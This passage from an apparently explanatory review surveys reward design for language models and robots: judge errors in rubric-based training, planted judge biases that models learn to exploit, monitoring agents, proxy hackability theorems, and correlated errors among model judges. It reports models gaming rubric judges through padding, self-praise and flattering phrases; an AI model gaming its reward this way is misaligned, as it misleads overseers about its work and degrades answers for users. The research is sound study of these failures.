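| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Some of the rise in false credit in the table may be noise, because a judge that makes random mistakes gives some false new credits at every check, and these make up a larger share of all new credits once the model stops improving. But the medical model did get worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score held up. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase in false credit under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

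The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. For example, one of the ankle criteria requires an answer to describe how blood pools in a lowered foot and to contrast this with raising the foot, and a judge might give full credit to an answer that only describes the pooling. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left incomplete. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate.

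Running a panel of three expensive models at every check is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model was to produce those answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score never showed when to stop.

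### When the judge is accurate and the rubric is incomplete

A better judge leaves a second problem, which Mahmoud and colleagues measured by keeping the panel and taking away the rubric. They compared answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

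| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges without a rubric still have instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions counted against the trained model, whose answers had become almost three times as long. They are sensible for judging medical advice, but they make this a comparison between two human-designed ways of grading. The gap was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

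Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they tended to get longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was not related to how many inclusion criteria the answers met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

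This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a model on more balanced rubrics, and they ran each setting only once. The panel is also made up of models, which may share errors with one another and with the training judges. It agreed fairly well with medical and science experts on whether an answer met a single criterion, but that doesn't show that experts would prefer the same answers overall.

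Even so, the design separates the judge's errors from the rubric's, which a single score would combine. Replacing the weak judge removed most of the false credit, and what remained came largely from a fault in the rubric, which the better judge applied faithfully. The overall quality rating also fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Similarly, dropping penalties in RubricHub avoided one kind of judge error but removed one of the few ways a rubric can discourage padding and false statements.

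### When criteria can make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause experimentally and attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

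The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the ankle example, if the cause and the warning signs counted only together, answer B would drop from 0.75 to 0.50, the same as A. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the length of the answers by 42% recovered almost none. So at least part of the loss came from how the criteria were combined.

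The incentive to mention more items was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A test like this takes little compute, but somebody has to think of which edits to try.

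A fuller version of the method has a model rewrite each group and add a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model does well on these criteria partly because it gives cautious answers, but these answers also leave out much of what HealthBench rewards.

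Rubrics did better in other fields. For writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the ordinary rubric-trained model in nearly every comparison, and for general conversation they preferred it in most. In science, one judge chose the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%. At least one of them must have judged those answers poorly, so removing the rubric doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict.

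### Changing the rubric during training

A natural reply is that the rubric should change during training. People who design rewards by hand correct them after seeing the results, and a model could do the same for a rubric. In Online Rubrics Elicitation, a model compares pairs of answers during training and derives new criteria from them. DR Tulu uses evolving rubrics to train a model for long research tasks. Both are meant to catch bad behaviors that appear only as the model changes, which fixed rubrics can miss.

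Benchmark scores alone are weak evidence of how well this works. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, DR Tulu's 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3, while Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, trained with fixed rubrics from RubricHub, scored 83.5. But the models differ in much more than their rubrics, and RubricHub takes some of its training questions from ResearchQA.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of one part of the idea, that a changing rubric is harder to exploit. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so no single shortcut earns reward every time. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science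 questions.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Peak score | Score at step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | about 46 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | about 53 |

Ignoring half the criteria made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. Stopping either run near its peak, around step 200, would have helped more. In medicine, the decline was milder and the benefit was smaller: dropping criteria gave an average late score of 30.1 instead of 28.2. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion could still reward the same shortcut. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest it may concentrate training on the criteria the model is already learning to game.

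Dropout changes which criteria count but can't add a missing one. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors but keeps the requirements the original rubric was meant to express. If the original omits something important, this restriction could preserve the omission. Without the restriction, the goal may change. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the rubric and the model together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training starts, on the grounds that fixes applied during training leave the rubric's own defects in place.

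### Criteria that a program can check

Judges make fewer exploitable mistakes when ordinary code does part of the grading. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. If a criterion concerns a value such as a time, a number or a position, a language model copies that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't mistakenly enter that value in place of the answer's. A judge grades the remaining criteria. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets zero reward, even if it earns easy points on other criteria.

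Across 15 benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 73.5. Training that checked only the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Yu and colleagues also built 1,000 faulty answers to see how often each version of the grader gave credit it shouldn't:

| Faulty answer | With program checks | Without |
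|---|---|---|
| Never states a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and nearly a fifth of the answers designed to fool the grader still succeeded. A language model still has to find the value in the answer, and it can be misled when it does. The approach also needs questions with known answers. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data, but no program can check whether an answer reassures a patient without dismissing the risks. Yu and colleagues also point out that the models that write the rubrics don't improve during training, so rubric quality can limit the whole method.

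### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model starts to exploit them. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias on purpose. Their testbed, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

biased reward = clean reward + α × b.

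The clean reward is a judge's normal rubric score. A second judge sets the bonus b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The main experiments used α = 0.5. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and self-praise. The testbed records the clean reward and the bonus separately, so researchers can see when the model starts to earn the bonus while doing worse on the task.

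A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. The table shows when this began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones.

| Training questions | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
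| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of questions, the model began exploiting a bias later if the favored feature tended to appear in poor answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training discourages such a feature at first, so the model takes longer to learn that it raises the reward. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the delay matters in practice because a developer who tested the self-praise judge for 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The two runs without exploitation might also have shown it with more training.

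The late discoveries did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise. Judges can also have this weakness when no one has planted it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge using RubricHub's criteria could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct. *MetaRubric* describes judges that accepted empty assurances in place of the required content.

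Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to look for exploitation in the training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared answers from early and late in training and found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps relative to the reference. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. So the agent could do much of the monitoring of a training run, at least when there is one planted bias to find. It does not correct the reward, and the clean score that defines success in these tests is a model's judgment, with whatever biases that model already had.

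## Why some human choice has to remain

In all of these systems, people made at least one choice that determined what the machine would pursue. A better system might not need that choice, for example if it could infer what people want from their behavior. Two theorems and an argument about information limit how much human choice a system can remove, but none proves that the remaining choice has to be large.

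### Wishes that behaviour can't reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that could explain observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it can't identify a person's wishes from behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on two unknowns. The reward function R represents the person's wishes, and the planner p is the procedure that turns those wishes into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

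Suppose a person can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least four explanations fit:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower value | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever its value | Tea |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the first drink on the menu, which is tea | Tea |

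A machine using the first explanation would serve tea, while one using the second or fourth would serve coffee. A new menu with coffee at the top could rule out the fourth. But no observation can distinguish a perfect maximiser of R from a perfect minimiser of −R, because reversing both the values and the rule leaves every choice the same. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

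They use an earlier theorem to show how bad this can be. Whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible loss. If tea and coffee can each be worth anywhere from −1 to 1, a machine that always serves tea could lose 2 points, because coffee might be worth 1 and tea −1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

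When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length.

Simplicity may even favour a wrong explanation. A realistic account of a person has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The third explanation in the table needs no such detail, because it copies the person's behaviour and gives them no wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that the realistic account is longer. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Somebody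 could design a language in which the right account is the shortest, but they would need to know the right account first.

People therefore have to add assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, because observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One as short as "people usually take the drink they prefer" is enough to conclude that the tea drinker prefers tea. The theorem proves that some assumption is necessary, but not that people must supply much information. People often agree about what somebody else wants, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions. Reward models contain one too, since their formula assumes that people tend to choose the better clip.

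The choice of assumption affects how much an observer can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning how to act. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best action in each state but can't tell how the others compare. If the observer assumes a specific formula under which better actions are more likely, it can estimate the whole reward function, at least for states that the agent visits often.

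Even with such a formula, behaviour supplies fewer numbers than the observer needs to work out the rewards. Applying the count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to ten states with two actions each gives 20 unknown rewards, but only ten independent probabilities in the agent's policy. Part of this ambiguity is harmless because it amounts to potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. But it is harmless only if the observer has the right model of how people weigh the future, and research on human behaviour suggests that people don't discount delayed rewards by a constant factor per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy.

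Looking at how someone decides, as well as what they do, could help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code could show which explanation is right, but only if a variable named "probability of winning" really stands for that. Eureka relied on the same kind of assumption when it gave its language model simulator code with variable names chosen by programmers.

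### When a proxy can't mislead

If people write a reward themselves, it doesn't have to match their wishes exactly. A simpler reward would be safe if raising it could never make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigated when this is possible. They call the written reward the proxy, and they call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

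J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, no policy can gain on the proxy while losing on the true reward, and the two rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms and loses at most the kitchen.

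That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic nine times in ten, and never cleans the bedroom. It averages 0.9 points on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Fixed plans could change the proxy only in whole points, but random ones allow a proxy gain of 0.1 to come with a true reward loss of 0.9.

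Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small change to a stochastic policy raises its expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the ranking of policies, but a reward that leaves out part of what people want generally changes it.

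Restricting the set of policies helps only if it rules out these small changes. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule them out. If the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but finding one is harder. If the three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable under fixed plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone. A designer would have to know the true values to tell the two cases apart.

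A Eureka search chooses among at most 80 trained policies, so a fitness function F can work well if it ranks them correctly. But nobody knows in advance which policies the search will produce, and a larger search will produce others.

The theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disaster and covers policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It would score badly on dishwashing but very well on what people want. They stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

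*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition of reward hacking. It starts from an existing policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method rules out hacking in this weaker sense. An imperfect reward can therefore be good enough, but somebody has to choose the comparison policy and supply the feedback for the repair.

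### How many bits a person must supply

Information theory can measure how much people have to specify, which neither theorem does. Suppose a million rewards are equally likely to be the one a person wants. Picking out the right one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Now suppose a pretrained language model is given the person's request for a "safe" walking robot and, using what it learned in training about robots and people, assigns the right reward a probability of 1 in 16. The person then needs to supply only log₂ 16, or 4, more bits.

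The user's share has shrunk in this example. Earlier human writing supplied the other 16 bits, and many users can reuse it. But the reduction depends on how well the model's probabilities fit this user. If the model gives the right reward a probability of only 1 in 16 million, the user needs about 24 bits, more than with no model at all. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a model that makes common wishes easier to specify must make some unusual ones harder. A user who doesn't notice this will probably say too little and get a reward that the model gives a higher probability. Xie and colleagues' robot lay down the wrong way up for this kind of reason, although a short correction fixed it.

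In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then ask how much shorter the program can be if it may use a trained language model. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so they searched for short programs, which gives an upper limit. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes (about the size of one photograph) or less could get strong performance from a model on some of these tasks.

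A model that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance. Further training by its developers cut this by several orders of magnitude, so part of what the user no longer has to supply came from the developers' choices in that training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that even smaller changes to a model, often under one kilobyte, came close to the results of full training on some tasks, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. In both studies, the researchers already had a way to score the answers. The results show that a model can need very little extra information to do a task, but they don't measure how much a person has to specify to define good performance.

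In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply the information argument to the goal itself. In their model, a designer sends a message about the true reward, and the agent builds its proxy from that message. The proxy can carry no more information about the true reward than the message contains. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

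One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, almost none of its changes will be accepted, so it does little harm. It becomes dangerous when it is competent enough to pursue the wrong goal effectively. Their proof applies only to rewards that stay fixed and depend on outcomes alone, and they find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can give good results. Their count also has to include whatever a pretrained model has learned from human writing about what people want, unless the starting probabilities already reflect it. A short prompt therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because most of the information may have come from pretraining.

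More human feedback may not be enough to capture what people value. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a channel with limited capacity. People compress their values into judgments, then express those judgments as ratings or comparisons. If the channel loses information about their values, a minimum level of error remains no matter how much data they provide.

A search can supply some bits too, but only a few if it is slow. Each time Eureka picks the best of 16 rewards, the choice conveys at most 4 bits, so five rounds convey at most 20, though its text summaries can carry more. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, makes this point about outer loops that search for learning algorithms. Each trial may involve training a whole system, so the loop gets few trials and can't contribute much of the design. Byrnes estimates that one automated search for a loss function supplied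 at most 104 bits, while people wrote the rest of the algorithm, probably thousands of lines of code. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes therefore expects people to keep designing the learning algorithms and to use outer loops mainly for adjusting their settings.

When Byrnes wrote this in 2021, he knew of no automated search for a whole learning algorithm that had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since weakened that part of the argument. Its meta-gradients show how to change every parameter of the update rule, so each trial can provide much more information than a single score. But people still decided that the rule would work by setting targets for an agent's policy and predictions. And a faster outer loop would still take its goal from the rewards in its training environments.

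### Treating a written reward as evidence

If people can't write a perfect reward, a machine could treat the one they write as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with a robot that must cross a map to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered.

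The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it have the same V on a map without lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence for either, and the robot should remain uncertain.

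Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the short route crosses one square of lava:

| Route | Total if lava is harmless | Total if lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava, 4 steps | −4 | −14 |
| Around the lava, 7 steps | −7 | −7 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses only the first column and crosses the lava. A robot that is uncertain about the reward may cross too. If it gives the second column a probability of 10%, crossing has an average total of −5, which is still better than the total for going around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considered plausible, which makes it go around.

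In simulations, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when robots received only raw sensor readings, with no variable for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The program could misclassify lava as the target, which hurt the robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, but could only consider rewards that were weighted sums of the raw readings.

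The method asks less of the designer, who no longer has to think of lava. But it needs other inputs:

- The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind.
- Its list of possible rewards has to include the true one or something close to it. In these experiments, every reward on the list was a weighted sum of the robot's measurements.
- Somebody has to decide how cautious the robot should be. Planning for the worst case makes it avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a giant pot of gold.

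The assumption about designers is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it can be wrong. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, one participant wrote a reward that made the agent drink forever. Inverse reward design would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the participant wanted, because it assumes that the agent's behaviour in the training environment is roughly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same assumption and still needs a starting probability for each possible true reward.

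### Feedback at every level

A machine could learn the assumptions in inverse reward design, but then somebody has to specify how it learns them. Abram Demski describes this regress in *Learning Normativity*, a research proposal from 2020. A machine can try to learn values that people can't write down, and if people can't specify exactly how it should learn them, it can try to learn that too. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem one level up.

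Demski compares learning correct behaviour to learning a language. Speakers make mistakes, teachers are sometimes wrong, and nobody can state every rule of grammar, yet nearly everyone learns to speak well. A machine might learn in a similar way, from examples, rules and corrections, without treating any of them as certain. People should be able to correct its actions, its idea of a good action, and the way it interprets their corrections. What it learns at one of these levels should carry over to the others, since the levels continue endlessly and people can't give separate feedback on each.

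As a first attempt, Demski proposes a system built from quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that are probably safe, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring few per cent instead of searching for the highest-scoring action. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the starting actions would be catastrophic. Picking from the top 1% can raise that risk at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, even if every catastrophic action scores near the top. This limits the damage from a bad score, but only if the starting distribution is that safe.

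An ordinary quantilizer needs people to supply the score, the safe distribution and the percentage. In Demski's version, other quantilizers choose these, and further quantilizers choose the inputs to those. To avoid adding levels forever, the system looks for a stable distribution, one that another level of choosing would not change. People can give feedback about any part of the process, and the system uses it to revise its beliefs about which starting distribution to use.

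Demski lists serious problems with this design. The rule that translates feedback into changes stays fixed, so the system can't later learn that it has misunderstood a whole type of feedback. The starting distribution might also contain harmful programs that choose innocent-looking successors with hidden faults and then disappear. Feedback on the successors would not reach the programs that chose them. The calculation would be enormous, and the proposal includes no experiment.

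A language model might make some of this machinery unnecessary, because it can learn from human writing how people correct one another and apply this to corrections at several levels. Its developers could then ask it to question their instructions, their examples and how it interprets them. But they would still have to choose a model whose first interpretations are good enough for those corrections to work.

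## Whether the burden shrinks or is concentrated

Some human choice has to remain, but the theorems don't show how much work it takes or how much depends on it. The seven cases give a better idea of both. Six are methods for automating reward design, and the seventh is the benchmark study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

| Case | What the machine took over | What people still supplied | Where misspecification appeared | Who could notice it |
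|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a reward | Choosing the reward's numbers or network weights | Fitness function, space of candidates, training tasks, length of a life | In the fitness function | Anyone who watched the agent |
| Learned losses and update rules | Working out the loss or the learning algorithm | Rewards in the training environments, length of each inner run | In those rewards, and in what the outer loop never tested | Researchers who trained for longer, moved the target or changed the partners |
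| Generated reward code | Writing and revising the reward | Fitness function, variables, task description, rules for ending an episode | In the fitness function | Readers of its code, and people who ran the real robot |
| A model as judge | Ranking trained agents | Task description, labelled data, limits for the final test | In what the description left open | People who knew the task well |
| Benchmark study | Writing rewards and, in some methods, ranking them | Task descriptions, reference rewards, camera angles | In the descriptions and reference rewards | Viewers for flailing, but only force readings for crushing |
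| Preferences and principles | Predicting people's choices, later making many of them | Comparisons, instructions to the judges, written principles | In the reward model's guesses, and in choices based on a misleading view | People with a better view, or who read many replies together |
| Rubrics | Writing criteria and grading with them | Questions, rules for a good rubric, prompts | In lenient grading and missing criteria | Stronger judges, and graders without the rubric |

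In every row, people found the fault using something the training loop didn't use, such as a longer run, a force reading or their own eyes. Automation replaced time-consuming work, but people kept most of the choices that set the goal. Whether that makes the burden smaller depends on how one measures it.

### Hours and information

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to train robots for 100 tasks, and an engineer needs ten hours to design a reward for one task by hand. The company could instead spend 200 hours building a judge that works for every task, then one hour per task checking the trained robot. For n tasks, hand design takes 10n hours and the judge takes 200 + n. With 22 tasks, hand design takes slightly less time, at 220 hours against 222, but from 23 tasks on, the judge saves time. For all 100 tasks, the judge takes 300 hours instead of 1,000.

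The break-even point depends heavily on the checking time. If checking takes c hours per task, the company breaks even after 200/(10 − c) tasks, or 100 tasks with eight hours of checking. Checking can easily take that long. The 1,400 comparisons in one of Hazra and colleagues' searches would take 12 to 16 hours to view, even if people watched both videos at once. The 200 hours may also be too low, since Lehman noted that researchers often repair a fitness function before the experiment they report.

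On the other hand, the company would still save time after a serious mistake. Suppose it finds out after the last task that the judge is faulty, builds a new one from scratch and checks every robot again. It will have spent 600 hours, still far below 1,000. (This leaves out the computing time for retraining, and any harm from robots already at work.) Effort should therefore shrink for anyone with many similar tasks.

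Sharing a judge reduces the information people must specify only where the tasks have something in common. If all 100 robots work near people, someone can write a force limit into the judge's instructions once, but they must still specify where each robot should put its cup or tool. If each task needs 20 bits and 15 of them are the same for every task, 100 separate specifications take 2,000 bits, while a shared one takes 15 + 100 × 5 = 515. Whether a pretrained model reduces the total further depends on whether one counts the human writing it learned from.

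### One fault in 100 tasks

Sharing one judge makes the tasks more likely to fail together. Suppose each hand-written reward has a 10% chance of a serious fault, independently of the others. The company should then expect about ten faulty tasks, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in a thousand. Now suppose the judge also has a 10% chance of a serious fault, such as ignoring how hard a robot grips. There is then a 10% chance that all 100 tasks are affected, because the judge selects every robot by the same standard, and a 90% chance that none are.

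The average is ten faulty tasks either way. A company that can repair robots one at a time may not care whether the faults are spread out or happen together, but a hospital would care if all its robots gripped too hard on the same day.

Mistakes in hand-written rewards aren't really independent either. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' study reasoned state by state and overlooked how rewards add up, so they made similar mistakes. A hundred engineers with the same training might repeat the same mistake in many of their rewards, which would weaken the contrast with the judge.

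Suppose an hour of checking has a 5% chance of exposing a fault, however the company designed the reward. With hand design, each of the ten faulty rewards gets one check, so on average 9.5 go undetected. A fault in the judge gets 100 checks, and the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, somebody would find it by the twentieth task. This is a strong argument for sharing a judge, because a shared fault is easier to find and one correction fixes it everywhere.

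But the calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the fault. If every check relies on video, and video doesn't show grip force, 100 checks are no better than one, and the fault reaches all 100 tasks undetected. The same thing happens if a language model does the checking and misses the same things as the judge.

### Models that are wrong together

An obvious safeguard is to use one or more models from other companies as checkers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted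 how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on them too. Which models agreed most matters more for oversight. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

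Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the rest. A model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it, so judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when they differed from the key. A judge like this would presumably reward a model in training for the mistakes they share.

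Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure of similarity, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 on the correct answer, plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 on a wrong one, for a total of 0.52. If they actually agree with probability 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would.

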